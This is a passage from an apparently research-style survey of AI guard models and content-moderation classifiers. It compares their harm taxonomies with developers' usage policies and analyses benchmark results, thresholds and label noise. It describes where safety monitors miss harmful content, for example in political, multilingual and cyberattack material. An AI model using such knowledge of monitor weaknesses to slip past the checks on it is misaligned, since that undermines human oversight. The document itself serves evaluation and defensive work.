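- Tongyi's *通义用户服务协议* (2025) is the Chinese user agreement for Alibaba's Tongyi assistant, effective 28 March 2025. It bans content that subverts state power, harms the nation's honour, defames heroes and martyrs, or promotes "feudal superstition". A separate list of "undesirable" content includes misleading headlines, hype about scandals, inappropriate comments on disasters, and vulgarity.
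- Qwen's *使用政策* (2025) is the Chinese usage policy for the Qwen assistant, effective 13 December 2025. It opens with copyright and gives an example of a risky prompt, a request to draw a company's character. It keeps the rules on sexual innuendo and disasters, but has no list of political offences, only a general duty to obey the law.
- Alibaba's *Model Governance* is an undated English page with six prohibited uses: harm to minors, privacy violations, harmful content such as terrorism or self-harm, fraud and misrepresentation, exploitation, and inferring people's emotions at work or school.

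Suppose a user asks for a truthful but humiliating account of a government failure. Publishing the account could break the March 2025 agreement, because a company could say it harms the nation's honour, but nothing on the English page forbids it.

### Why a policy and a guard model don't match

A guard model usually receives only text, while many company rules concern how the text is used. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines campaigning as generating or distributing messages at scale for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. A campaign may use OpenAI's tools to help draft a speech that a person will deliver, but not to write segmented campaign emails, even if a person reviews each one before it is sent. The same passage praising a candidate is therefore allowed in the speech but banned in the emails, and a classifier given only that passage can't distinguish the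 two uses.

The wording of a request also may not show whether the user has permission. A server owner's security team and an attacker may use the same words to ask for help finding a weakness in a web server. Anthropic warns users that its real-time safeguards sometimes block output and that a block alone doesn't mean they have broken the policy. It also runs programmes through which security and life science professionals can apply for adjusted safeguards. In these areas the filter is stricter than the policy, presumably because Anthropic would rather block some legitimate work than miss someone making a weapon.

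A guard model can also check for far fewer harms than its developer's policy forbids. Google bans phishing, malware, copyright infringement and unsupervised automated decisions about people's jobs or housing. ShieldGemma, its open guard model for text, has no category for any of these.

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), which describes Alibaba's open guard model, includes a category called "Politically Sensitive Topics" that has no equivalent on the company's English page. Despite its name, the category covers only deliberate falsehoods about public figures, past events or government actions, and only if they are demonstrably untrue and could deceive the public or harm society. It does not cover a truthful account of a government failure, so Qwen3Guard's written policy is more permissive than the Tongyi agreement. The trained model may still be stricter than its written policy, because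 Alibaba used other Qwen models to label much of the data, and Qwen3Guard learned from how those models applied the term "politically sensitive".

A guard model's score isn't enough to show that a company enforces its usage policy. The company also needs evidence about accounts, permissions and how people distribute the output.

### Where the guard models' lists came from

Meta's Llama Guard 3 (2024) and Llama Guard 4 (2025) have fourteen categories. Meta had written the list for the original Llama Guard itself, but later adopted the thirteen hazards from MLCommons' first benchmark:

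- violent crimes, nonviolent crimes, sex-related crimes and child sexual exploitation
- defamation, hate, privacy and intellectual property
- indiscriminate weapons, and suicide and self-harm
- sexual content, specialized advice and elections

Meta added the fourteenth, code interpreter abuse, for models that can run code.

*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* defines its own list of harm categories, intended to cover widely recognised social and ethical concerns. Eight categories apply to both prompts and responses: violence, nonviolent illegal acts, sexual content, personal information, suicide and self-harm, unethical acts, politically sensitive topics, and copyright. A ninth, jailbreaks, applies only to prompts.

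"Unethical Acts" is by far the broadest of Qwen3Guard's categories, covering hate speech, harassment, threats, defamation, extremism, insults and offensive language. An operator who sees this label can't tell whether the user swore or praised a terrorist group. The sexual content category mentions rape, incest and sexual slavery, but not minors. OpenAI reports apparent child sexual abuse material to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. A company with a similar policy couldn't use Qwen3Guard's labels alone to find the cases it has to report.

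Google's ShieldGemma (2024) has only four categories, all written by Google: sexually explicit content, dangerous content, hate speech and harassment. *Aegis2.0* notes that ShieldGemma is designed to check one policy at a time, so covering several categories takes several passes. IBM's Granite Guardian (2024) draws on the company's AI Risk Atlas, a catalogue of AI risks for businesses. It has a general "harm" category and narrower ones for social bias, profanity, sexual content, violence, unethical behaviour and jailbreaks. It also checks for problems other than harmful content, such as answers that the source documents don't support.

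Nvidia built the list in *Aegis2.0* partly from other lists and partly from its annotators' comments. The researchers first chose twelve core categories that overlapped with OpenAI's moderation system, Google's Perspective comment filter, Llama Guard and the MLCommons benchmark. When no category fitted, annotators could choose "Other" and describe the hazard in their own words. The researchers later standardised these descriptions into nine more categories:

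- illegal activity
- immoral or unethical content
- unauthorized advice
- political content, misinformation and conspiracy
- fraud and deception
- copyright, trademark and plagiarism
- high-risk government decision-making
- malware
- manipulation

Nvidia kept the combined list for its later Nemotron Safety Guard. The method lets annotators report harms the researchers didn't think of, but only if those harms appear in the sample, and very rare ones may not.

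### Five matters under five lists

The table shows where five kinds of content belong in each list. "Dedicated" means a category is mainly about that content. "Broader" means a wider category could cover it.

| Matter | Llama Guard 3 and 4 | Qwen3Guard | ShieldGemma | Granite Guardian | Aegis 2.0 and Nemotron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Election persuasion | None, unless it gives false voting information (elections) | Broader, if demonstrably false: politically sensitive topics | None | None | Broader: political, misinformation and conspiracy |
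| Defamation of an official | Dedicated: defamation | Broader: unethical acts or politically sensitive topics | Broader, if abusive: harassment | Broader: harm or unethical behaviour | Broader: harassment or political misinformation |
| Profanity | None | Broader: unethical acts | None | Dedicated: profanity | Dedicated: profanity |
| Help with a cyberattack | Broader: nonviolent crimes, or code interpreter abuse | Broader: nonviolent illegal acts | None by name | Broader: harm or unethical behaviour | Dedicated for malware; otherwise criminal planning or illegal activity |
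| Help with a biological weapon | Broader: indiscriminate weapons | Broader: violence | Broader: dangerous content | Broader: harm or violence | Broader: guns and illegal weapons |

This table compares written categories, and some of the cells are judgement calls. A model may flag content outside its listed categories or miss content within them.

None of the lists has a category for honest election persuasion. A truthful, one-sided email to a million voters would break OpenAI's policy, but Llama Guard's elections category covers false information about how, when and where to vote. Aegis comes closest, with a category that combines politics, misinformation and conspiracy theories. That category would cover the email only if an annotator read it as being for political content rather than political falsehoods. Anthropic and Google ban deception in politics but, unlike OpenAI, allow ordinary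 persuasion.

Most of the lists can cover a false accusation against an official, but they categorize it differently. Under Qwen3Guard's definitions, it could be either an unethical act or a politically sensitive topic, because the second category includes falsehoods about public figures. Two annotators could therefore agree that the text is unsafe but choose different categories. Among the company policies, OpenAI's names defamation, while Anthropic's doesn't use the word but bans misleading information about a person. Google's would cover the accusation under its rules on harassment or on violating other people's rights.

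The lists differ most on profanity. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't ban swearing, and neither Llama Guard nor ShieldGemma has a category for it. IBM's and Nvidia's guard models do. In its English terms, updated on 27 March 2026, the Chinese developer DeepSeek (2026) bans "vulgar" content in the same clause as hateful and defamatory content. If a user swears in a harmless request for a recipe, the message should be flagged under IBM's and Nvidia's lists but not under Llama Guard's or ShieldGemma's.

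The biological weapon shows the opposite problem. The five lists appear to agree because it fits a category in each, but none gives it a category of its own. Llama Guard comes closest, with one category for biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons and powerful explosives. Qwen3Guard's list puts a recipe for a pathogen under the same label as a description of a fist fight. Anthropic's usage policy is far more specific and separately bans modifying a biological agent to make it spread more easily or resist treatment.

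### Why developers diverge

Local law explains much of the political content. The Tongyi agreement tells users to comply with China's Cybersecurity Law and its interim measures on generative AI, and the banned content closely follows the concerns in the official list of 31 risks. CSET, the Georgetown centre that translated that list, describes the guidelines on questions about China's political system and history as specific to a tightly censored internet. Foreign companies' products sold in China carry similar restrictions. Alibaba Cloud's AI policy for the products that Salesforce, an American company, sells there requires customers to uphold "the core values of socialism" and not to generate content inciting subversion.

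Law can't be the whole explanation, because Alibaba publishes some rules with political clauses and some without. Its English page is for an international audience. DeepSeek's English terms apparently are too, and their restrictions on use include no clause on political content.

Developers also leave out risks their product doesn't face and add ones their customers care about. Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026), in *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, excluded code interpreter abuse because their system can't run code. They added leaks of confidential corporate information, which they say no public standard covers. Nvidia wanted specific categories because a company that blocks a request usually needs to tell the user why.

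The available training data limits how finely a developer can divide harm. Cruz Filho and colleagues merged child sexual exploitation into a wider sexual category and weapons into a category for physical harm, partly because public datasets had too few examples of either. They also had to sort the data by licence, and only 75,112 of about 97,000 prompts were licensed for commercial use. Nvidia faced the same restriction. According to *Aegis2.0*, GPT-4 generated 85% of the training data in WildGuardMix, a popular safety dataset, which restricts the dataset's commercial use.

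A company with enough resources can get around some of these limits. The Qwen team broke its policy into finer topics, wrote seed prompts for them and had language models generate more. For explosives, it gave the models keywords such as "TNT" and "black powder". It also paired unsafe prompts with safe ones of the same form, such as a request to make a bomb and a request to make a cake, so that the guard model wouldn't learn to treat the word "make" as a sign of danger. Lack of data is therefore a weaker justification for Alibaba or Google than for a small team. Even so, synthetic examples depend on how the generating model phrases dangerous requests, which may not be how an expert would phrase them.

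Commercial risk is harder to document, because companies rarely give it as a reason. IBM and Nvidia both sell to businesses, and they may include profanity in their harm categories because a customer such as a bank probably doesn't want its chatbot to swear at people. OpenAI bans using its models' output to train rival models. It justifies the ban on safety grounds, since a copied model may have the original's abilities without its safeguards, but the ban also protects OpenAI's business.

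Companies also change their lists of prohibited uses in response to new capabilities. Anthropic added a section on attacks against computers and networks in its *Usage policy update* (2025), citing the rapid progress of AI agents, including its own Claude Code. Among the factors the company said it considers in *Updating our usage policy* (2024) were the practical uses of its models, changing laws and better tools for detecting misuse.

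### One public standard or bespoke lists

The main argument for a public standard is that it makes results comparable. Cruz Filho and colleagues argue that when a developer invents a taxonomy, nobody can cite the resulting verdicts or compare them with those of other systems. They had this problem with their own models, which they could compare with Llama Guard 3, which uses MLCommons' hazards, but not directly with ShieldGemma, Granite Guardian or WildGuard, which use different harm categories. A standard also lets small teams reuse definitions that a large group has already debated.

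The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* argues that conflicting policies make labels unreliable for training and evaluation, but also that real deployments need different safety standards. Alibaba responded by writing another list of categories and adding a label between safe and unsafe for content on which policies disagree. The middle label helps operators choose how strict to be, but others now have one more list to map to their own categories.

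One argument for custom harm lists is legal, since a provider in China has to deal with subversion whether or not MLCommons lists it. A fixed standard can also miss harms that people discover while labelling. Nvidia's annotators found enough malware, fraud and manipulation to justify separate categories, and its researchers report that naming the finer categories improved the model's safe/unsafe classification on another dataset.

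Two developers who adopt the same standard may still use different lists. Meta took thirteen hazards from MLCommons' early work. AILuminate 1.0 has twelve and puts elections under specialized advice. Cruz Filho and colleagues left elections out because they considered that part of the standard unstable. All three lists come from MLCommons, but they would treat a false claim about polling hours differently. Lists that companies write themselves are hardly more stable. The changelog for OpenAI's policies has fourteen entries since February 2021, although some record only edits to the wording.

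A standard taxonomy seems better for comparing models, while a developer's own list seems better for running a product. A developer can use both by enforcing its own finer categories and merging them into the standard's when it reports results. Aegis's categories can partly be merged this way, because they separate threats, harassment and profanity. Qwen3Guard's can't, because "Unethical Acts" covers both hate and defamation, which AILuminate counts separately.

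Cruz Filho and colleagues' seven categories are also too broad. For benchmarking, they convert each category back into the AILuminate hazards it covers, a step they call "lossy but consistent", so a flag for physical harm becomes a flag for both violent crimes and indiscriminate weapons. Splitting the physical harm category would require more examples of weapons requests than the public datasets contain.

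## Existing classifiers scored on datasets labelled under other policies

The most direct way to test whether taxonomy differences matter is to run an existing guard model on a dataset that someone else labelled. Several recent studies have done this, and most report large drops in performance, though a mismatch between taxonomies is only one possible cause.

### One model, two sets of labels

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* compares Alibaba's guard model with several others, including the Allen Institute for AI's WildGuard and Nvidia's Nemotron Safety Guard, which the report shortens to NemoGuard. Qwen3Guard's middle label, "controversial", counts as unsafe in strict mode and safe in loose mode. The table gives F1 scores, out of 100, for English prompts from Nvidia's Aegis dataset and OpenAI's moderation dataset.

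| Guard model | Aegis | OpenAI moderation |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 89.4 | 72.1 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 70.3 | 82.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 71.5 | 79.5 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | 91.4 | 68.8 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, loose | 76.0 | 81.3 |

WildGuard scores 19 points higher than ShieldGemma on Aegis but 10 points lower on OpenAI's set. According to the report, WildGuard fits the Aegis labels well but flags too much under OpenAI's more permissive ones. ShieldGemma does better on OpenAI's set than on Aegis, which suggests that OpenAI's set isn't simply harder.

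The two Qwen3Guard rows are better evidence because they differ only in how the model treats controversial items. The prompts, language and training data are the same. Strict mode scores 15 points higher than loose mode on Aegis but 12 points lower on OpenAI's set, so the two datasets seem to have different thresholds. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) found a similar pattern with much simpler classifiers. When trained on WildGuard's data and tested on ToxicChat, a set of real messages to a chatbot, they had high recall but low precision. Qwen3Guard also does better on ToxicChat in loose mode.

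The Qwen3Guard report gives the 8B model an average of 90.0 across seven English prompt datasets, but this takes the better score from strict or loose mode on each dataset. With the mode fixed, the average is 86.2 in strict mode and 86.3 in loose mode, slightly below the 87.0 of *PolyGuard* (2025), a guard model for 17 languages. An operator who knows the policy in advance can pick a suitable mode, but the comparison is uneven because the other models had only one setting.

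### Chinese political content

The largest gaps in the report are on PolST, Alibaba's in-house set of politically sensitive Chinese content. Alibaba also translated some English datasets into Chinese, which helps show how much of the gap comes from language.

| Guard model | ToxicChat, English | ToxicChat, Chinese | WildGuardTest, English | WildGuardTest, Chinese | PolST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
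| Llama Guard 3 8B | 53.8 | 46.6 | 76.4 | 70.3 | 19.8 |
| WildGuard 7B | 70.8 | 65.6 | 88.9 | 82.0 | 17.8 |
| NemoGuard 8B | 75.6 | 51.0 | 81.6 | 60.7 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | 68.9 | 68.0 | 88.9 | 88.0 | 88.6 |

WildGuard's F1 falls by five to seven points when the same prompts are in Chinese, but its score on PolST is 48 points below the lower of its two Chinese scores. Language therefore can't explain most of the failure. PolST has 1,412 prompts, 862 of them harmful, so a filter that flagged every prompt would have an F1 of 75.8. WildGuard scored 17.8, which means it caught only about 10% of the harmful prompts.

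The most likely explanation is a difference in scope. Llama Guard's list covers false voting information and defamation, but not falsehoods about history or government actions in general. A guard model trained on that list would not be expected to flag a false account of a historical event, but failing to do so counts as a miss under Alibaba's labels. NemoGuard's score is harder to explain this way, because Nvidia's list has a political category. NemoGuard also loses 21 to 25 points from translation alone, so its poor Chinese probably explains part of its score.

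PolST also favours Qwen3Guard, because Alibaba wrote the policy, trained the guard model to follow it and built the test set. Even so, Qwen3Guard's score falls to 72.3 in loose mode, which is worse than flagging everything.

Evidence from outside Alibaba supports the same conclusion. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) found that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 5.2% of material on topics sensitive in China, while DeepSeek's chatbot refused 30.9%. DeepSeek's refusal rates in English and Chinese were within one percentage point of each other, which suggests the subject mattered more than the language. But a chatbot's refusals aren't the same as a guard model's labels, and the study measured only how often the systems flagged or refused material, not their accuracy.

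Another study, *CHILLGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), tested Qwen3Guard itself on data from outside Alibaba. It introduced a Chinese guard model with five groups and 31 categories, the same structure as the official Chinese list. On the study's test set of 51,745 items, its 8B model had an F1 of 89.8. Qwen3Guard in strict mode came second with about 77, so sharing a language and a legal system didn't remove the gap. As with PolST, the test was made by the developers of the top-scoring model.

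*TWGuard* (Chu, Wang and Huang, 2026) compared guard models on prompts from Taiwan and concluded that regional political terms, local internet slang and the mixing of Taiwanese Hokkien with Mandarin were major causes of errors in existing models. Some failures on Chinese political content may therefore come from unfamiliar vocabulary, even where a guard model's taxonomy covers the subject.

### RabakBench in four languages

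*Lost in Localization* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025) introduced RabakBench, a benchmark from Singapore's government technology agency and the Singapore University of Technology and Design. It has 1,341 items in Singlish, the English-based creole that many Singaporeans speak, each translated into Chinese, Malay and Tamil.

The taxonomy has six categories. Four of them have two levels of severity:

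- Hate is discriminatory at level 1, and calls for harm at level 2.
- Sexual content is unsuitable for minors at level 1, and for everyone at level 2.
- Self-harm covers suicidal thoughts at level 1, and action or suicide at level 2.
- Other misconduct is socially unacceptable at level 1, and illegal at level 2.

Insults and physical violence have no levels. The definition of hate is based on eight traits protected by Singapore's constitution and employment guidelines. Sexuality isn't one of them, so abuse of gay people counts as an insult, though it would count as hate under many foreign taxonomies.

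To compare 13 guardrails, the researchers mapped the taxonomies of 11 of them onto their own list. Some of the mappings show how rough a crosswalk can be:

| Guardrail and category | RabakBench category |
|---|---|
| Azure AI Content Safety: hate | Insults, or hate at either level |
| OpenAI: threatening hate | Hate (level 2) and violence |
| Llama Guard: defamation | Insults |
| Llama Guard: sexual content | Sexual (level 2) |
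| ShieldGemma: dangerous content | Misconduct at either level |
| Qwen3Guard: unethical acts | Hate (level 1), insults and misconduct (level 1) |

A calm, false claim that someone took bribes is defamation but hardly an insult. Level 1 of the sexual category includes a remark about how condoms work, which Llama Guard's mapping leaves out. A flag under any mapped category counts toward the main score, but a model that allows sex education apparently still loses points for not flagging the remark.

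Qwen3Guard had the highest average F1 across the four languages, at 82.3, followed by OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard at 81.7. The researchers gave gpt-oss-safeguard the benchmark's own taxonomy as its policy, an advantage the others didn't have. Llama Guard 3 scored 51.4, ShieldGemma 31.7 and Google's Perspective 28.4. But 76.6% of the items are unsafe, so flagging every item would give an F1 of 86.7, higher than any guardrail's average.

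Chua and colleagues contrast WildGuard's average of 47.3 across four languages with its 86.1 on standard English benchmarks. Most of that drop is due to language. WildGuard scores 78.9 in Singlish, 68.8 in Chinese, 39.0 in Malay and 2.3 in Tamil, although the items and their labels are the same. In Singlish, the change of taxonomy, the slang and the new items together lower its score by about seven points.

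Llama Guard 3, by contrast, scores between 46.8 and 54.8 in all four languages, so something other than language must be lowering its scores. Its taxonomy may be one cause, but 21.8% of the benchmark consists of adversarial items, which the researchers found through an automated search for items that five guardrails misclassified. Llama Guard 3 was one of the five, and the others included the OpenAI, Azure and Amazon tools, so the test is harder for these systems than for WildGuard or Qwen3Guard.

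Local usage causes errors too. Singaporeans may talk about jumping onto the train tracks to express frustration, and most of the guardrails flagged this as self-harm. Changing the list of categories wouldn't fix that mistake.

### When profanity counts as a safety failure

Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) tested 14 guard models on 79,331 English items in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*. They concluded that some widely used models miss up to 75% of unsafe content, which is the figure for gpt-oss-safeguard. Llama Guard 4 missed 67% and ShieldGemma 2B missed 55%. Qwen3Guard 4B had the highest recall, at 84%.

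The dataset explains much of this result. About 85% of the items, including every safe one, are snippets of web text from RealToxicityPrompts. The researchers called a snippet unsafe if any of seven Perspective scores was above 0.5, so Perspective, itself a classifier, supplied the labels for nearly three quarters of the unsafe items. Each score was an average for a prompt and its continuation, but the guard model received only the prompt, so a harmless prompt could apparently count as unsafe because of its continuation.

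The researchers defined eight categories under the "safety" heading of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. These include profanity and harassment, neither of which has its own category in Llama Guard's list. They also removed items about cybercrime, copyright, financial crime and weapons, which are on Llama Guard's list. The test therefore included material that Llama Guard wasn't designed to catch and left out some of the material it was designed to catch.

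The size of the effect is hard to calculate. The category counts add up to 78,380, far more than the 43,393 unsafe items, so they must count some items more than once or include safe ones. Profanity accounts for 5,600, and Llama Guard 4 caught only 12% of it. But even if all 5,600 were unsafe, removing them would only reduce Llama Guard 4's overall miss rate from 67% to about 64%. Harassment matters more because it is a larger category. Together, harassment and profanity make up 37% of the category counts.

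Scope doesn't explain all the misses. Llama Guard 4 also missed about two thirds of the hate speech and 70% of the sexual content, although its list covers both. ShieldGemma has a harassment category but caught only 17% of the harassment. gpt-oss-safeguard did badly even though the researchers gave it prompts based on their own categories. A difference in thresholds seems likely, because a comment can score just above 0.5 on Perspective for being rude without being dangerous.

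The researchers tested other cut-offs and found that the top of the ranking was stable by recall but not by F1. At 0.5, Qwen3Guard comes second of the 14 models, with an F1 of 75.6. At 0.7, it drops to tenth with 49.4, below Llama Guard 4's 51.3. The text and the guard models are the same at both cut-offs, so the change in order comes entirely from the labels.

Ranking by recall also favours models that flag many items. A filter that flagged every item would rank first by recall and would beat eight of the 14 models by F1. Qwen3Guard's rank depended on how Harsh and colleagues scored its "controversial" label, a choice they made after the model was finished. When they counted the label as safe rather than unsafe, the model's recall fell from 84% to 47% and its rank from first to tenth, while its precision rose from 69% to 89%.

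### The direction of the errors

F1 combines misses and false alarms into one score, which makes it hard to tell a narrow taxonomy from a strict one. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark by Yibo Hu of the Illinois Institute of Technology, reports the two kinds of error separately. It takes about 200 items, half of them harmful, from each of seven safety datasets. Hu left out a dataset of everyday moral judgements when testing the guard models because it was outside their purpose.

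| System | False-positive rate | Share of harmful items missed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.8% | 34.5% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 3.8% | 50.2% |
| WildGuard 7B | 13.1% | 10.9% |
| Aegis 7B | 18.7% | 16.7% |
| Average of six general language models | 32.9% | 18.2% |

ShieldGemma misses half the harmful items but rarely flags a safe one. Poor understanding of the items is a less likely cause, because it would probably produce both kinds of error. The pattern fits ShieldGemma's narrow policy, which covers only four harm types, and Hu found that it missed most of the harms in BeaverTails, a dataset with 14 harm categories. But a high threshold for flagging would produce the same pattern, so the pattern alone can't show whether the policy or the threshold is responsible.

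It can help an operator choose between models. Hu calculates the expected cost of errors as:

*R = (1 − π) × FA + π × λ × Miss*

Here π is the share of traffic that is harmful, FA is the false-positive rate, and λ is how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. If 5% of traffic is harmful, then at the rates in the table WildGuard is better than Llama Guard 3 only when a miss is at least 6.7 times as bad as a false alarm. A company that blocks swearing and one that screens for weapons instructions would probably choose different classifiers.

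The direction of a model's errors can also depend on arbitrary details of the prompt. When Hu swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag", the main type of error changed in four of 12 tests of general language models. This is a reason to be careful about inferring a model's policy from its mistakes.

### Nineteen guardrails under industry policies

Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 19 guardrails on a much wider range of policies in *POLY-GUARD*, a benchmark also known as GuardSet-X. Like *BabelSafe* (2026), it starts from written policies. The researchers extracted over 1,000 rules from more than 150 documents in areas such as social media, finance, law and human resources. Language models then wrote unsafe examples that broke a rule and safe examples on the same topic.

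Performance varied greatly by field. In finance, IBM's Granite Guardian 3B had an F1 of 90.4, while Microsoft's Azure tool and one of OpenAI's two moderation tools scored zero. Both tools' harm categories focus on harms such as hate and violence, so it isn't surprising that they caught no insider trading. In social media, GPT-4o prompted to act as a guardrail had the best F1.

The researchers also compared versions of Llama Guard on Instagram's policy. Average F1 rose from 29.4 for the first version to 60.5 for the fourth, and F1 for misinformation rose from 4.5 to 69.2. F1 improved less consistently in common categories such as hate speech, where it peaked at 77.7 with version 3 and fell to 73.4 with version 4. The researchers concluded that newer versions cover more risks but can perform worse on familiar ones.

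That conclusion rests on a single platform, which Meta also owns. Results from other fields are less favourable to the newer versions:

| Version | Social messaging | EU AI Act | GDPR | Finance | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 1 | 33.1 | 13.0 | 16.1 | 23.7 | 61.9 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 49.7 | 47.8 | 64.4 | 64.6 | 88.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 61.2 | 37.0 | 32.7 | 49.6 | 81.6 |
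| Llama Guard 4 | 62.1 | 5.3 | 6.0 | 58.5 | 83.5 |

Coverage of the two European laws fell sharply after version 2. F1 on the AI Act dropped from 37.0 in version 3 to 5.3 in version 4, although both versions have the same fourteen categories. Something other than the category list must have caused that drop, such as the training data or how readily each model flags an item.

The study also finds that small models can beat larger ones. Its main example is Llama Guard 3 1B, which has a higher average F1 than the 8B version. But the 1B model does about as well as random guessing would, since the benchmark is half safe and half unsafe, and the model's F1 is between 46 and 52 in every field, with recall close to 50%.

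### Other causes of a low score

The case for failed transfer is weakest when a benchmark changes the policy and several other things at once.

A guard model can do badly on foreign data even when the categories are familiar. Chu and colleagues trained Llama Guard 3 further on Taiwanese data, using labels whose categories align with Llama Guard's, and the extra training still raised F1 by 0.289. Language may not explain the whole gain, because the annotators also left some controversial prompts for the chatbot to handle, and Llama Guard may have flagged them.

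An item's difficulty depends on its format as well as its subject. In coding and cybersecurity, most of the guardrails that Kang and colleagues compared did better on conversations than on single statements or instructions, by more than five points on average. The best control for difficulty would be a set of equally difficult items that both policies label the same way. If a model did well on these and badly on the disputed items, difficulty would be an unlikely explanation. None of the five main comparisons included this control.

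*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that pairs of language models disagreed on 10–20% of BeaverTails items. Suleymanov and colleagues had people review items where their system's flag conflicted with the dataset's label. They changed a label only if all three auditors agreed, which led them to change 14.67% of labels in BeaverTails and 14.44% in ToxicChat. But they judged the items by MLCommons' and OpenAI's policies, so some of the labels they changed may have been correct under the original policy.

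Label noise of this size can't explain the lowest scores. If 15% of the labels in a balanced benchmark were wrong at random, a perfect classifier would still have an F1 of 0.85. Noise could account for a gap of a few points, and Aegis may be especially affected. Hu had two language models relabel 25 items from each of six datasets. Their agreement with the original Aegis labels, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.68 and 0.61, but their agreement with each other was 0.91. The models' labels seem to reflect a shared interpretation that differed from Nvidia's.

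A model may do well on a dataset because it trained on similar examples. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) trained simple classifiers on 18 datasets of attacks, harmful requests and harmless prompts, then compared ordinary testing with testing on a whole dataset left out of training. AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random unsafe item above a random safe one, was 8.0 to 16.5 points higher in ordinary testing. Another classifier could tell which dataset a prompt came from 96.6% of the time, so the datasets contained many superficial clues that a classifier could learn. The study's classifiers were not finished guard models, but the same problem could affect WildGuard's score on WildGuardTest.

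| Study | Language | Item difficulty | Label noise | Training overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard report | Partly, through translated datasets | Not separated | Not separated | Not separated |
| RabakBench | Separated, with the same items in four languages | Not separated | Partly, through human checks | Not separated |
| Harsh and colleagues | English only | Partly, through results by source | Not separated, though they varied the cut-off | Not separated |
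| Safety-Flag | English only | Not separated | Partly, through a small audit | Partly, by reporting overlapping datasets separately |
| Poly-Guard | Not separated | Partly, through results by format | Not separated | Not separated |

The best evidence that policy affects scores comes from comparisons within these studies, such as Qwen3Guard's two modes and the change in Perspective's cut-off, which both show the effect of a threshold. Evidence about scope is less direct, because a dataset with an extra category also contains different text. Labelling the same text under two policies avoids that problem. *PolyGuard* had GPT-4o label prompts from two multilingual datasets twice, once with Llama Guard 3's instructions and once with Aegis's.

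## Experiments that change the labels and hold the rest fixed

Researchers can test the effect of labels more directly by training one model on the same text with different labels, or by scoring one model's answers against several sets of labels. Language and writing style stay constant, so they can't explain a change in the score.

### How Qwen3Guard got its middle label

Qwen3Guard's strict and loose modes differ only in whether "controversial" items count as unsafe. Alibaba had few examples of such items, so the Qwen team found a way to produce the label automatically. In early experiments, the team had noticed that changing the ratio of safe to unsafe training examples moves a model's boundary, so that borderline items switch from one label to the other. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes how the team used this:

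1. It split the training data evenly into two parts, A and B.
2. It trained two models on A with different ratios of safe to unsafe examples, so that one model flagged items more readily than the other.
3. Both models labelled B. Where they disagreed, the item became "controversial".
4. The team then swapped the parts, so that models trained on B labelled A.
5. It split the data again and used models trained on one half to correct labelling errors in the other, with the larger Qwen3-32B as their teacher.

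The split prevents each model from labelling examples it was trained on and may have memorised. Alibaba is inconsistent about which ratio produces which model. It writes in one passage that extra safe examples make a model more permissive, and in another that they produce the strict model. We can therefore conclude only that the ratio moves the boundary between safe and unsafe.

Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label marks items near the boundary of Alibaba's policy, which aren't necessarily those on which other policies differ. For example, Qwen3Guard's list covers offensive language, but Llama Guard's doesn't. If both of Alibaba's models learned to flag swearing, they would agree about it, so swearing would never be labeled controversial.

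Annotators for Nvidia's *Aegis2.0* gave ambiguous items a similar label, "needs caution". It was the majority choice for 3,840 of the 29,048 examples they annotated (13%). Nvidia counted all of these as safe in its experiments and left the stricter option, counting them as unsafe, for later work.

### What the middle label adds

Alibaba trained its 4B model with and without the "controversial" label. The table gives F1 scores for prompts, and the last column averages all seven English datasets in the test.

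| Version | ToxicChat | OpenAI moderation | Aegis | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the label | 71.1 | 70.2 | 86.1 | 85.8 |
| With the label, strict mode | 66.2 | 67.9 | 90.9 | 85.6 |
| With the label, loose mode | 80.9 | 80.2 | 75.3 | 85.1 |
| With the label, better mode for each dataset | 80.9 | 80.2 | 90.9 | 89.4 |

With the better mode, F1 rises by about 10 points on ToxicChat and OpenAI's set and by about 5 on Aegis. But the 89.4 average, like the 8B model's 90.0, is inflated because it uses the better mode for each dataset. In either fixed mode, the model does slightly worse on average than the version without the label. A fairer comparison would also let the version without the label use a different cut-off for each dataset.

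The label therefore doesn't seem to make the model better at recognising harm overall, but it does give operators a useful choice of two boundaries. A company whose policy resembles OpenAI's could gain 10 points by using loose mode, if it knows this in advance or can check it on some examples labelled under its own policy.

The choice of mode matters less for responses, where the largest gap between the modes on any dataset is about 7 points, compared with nearly 16 on Aegis prompts. The Qwen team suggests that datasets reflect different views about when to intervene. Some label borderline prompts safe on the assumption that the chatbot will answer safely, while others label a risky prompt unsafe even if the answer might have been harmless. This disagreement mostly disappears once there is an answer to judge.

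### The same items under three rules

Ding and colleagues built FlexBench to test changes in strictness by applying different rules to the same text. It has 2,000 prompts and 2,000 responses, each labeled with one of the five severity tiers. For violence, a prompt is moderate if it expresses a wish to hurt someone but doesn't ask for a method, high if it asks for specific tools, and extreme if it asks for a complete guide. The first kind of prompt is unsafe under the strict and moderate rules but safe under the loose one.

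Most existing guard models have no setting for strictness, so Ding and colleagues chose a new cut-off for each rule, using a separate validation set. They also reported how the models did with their ordinary decisions. These are the F1 scores for prompts:

| System | Strict | Moderate | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging every prompt | 66.7 | 54.5 | 40.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B, ordinary decisions | 48.3 | 54.0 | 56.6 |
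| Llama Guard 3 8B, new cut-offs | 66.7 | 54.0 | 56.6 |
| WildGuard 7B, new cut-offs | 78.8 | 74.4 | 59.2 |
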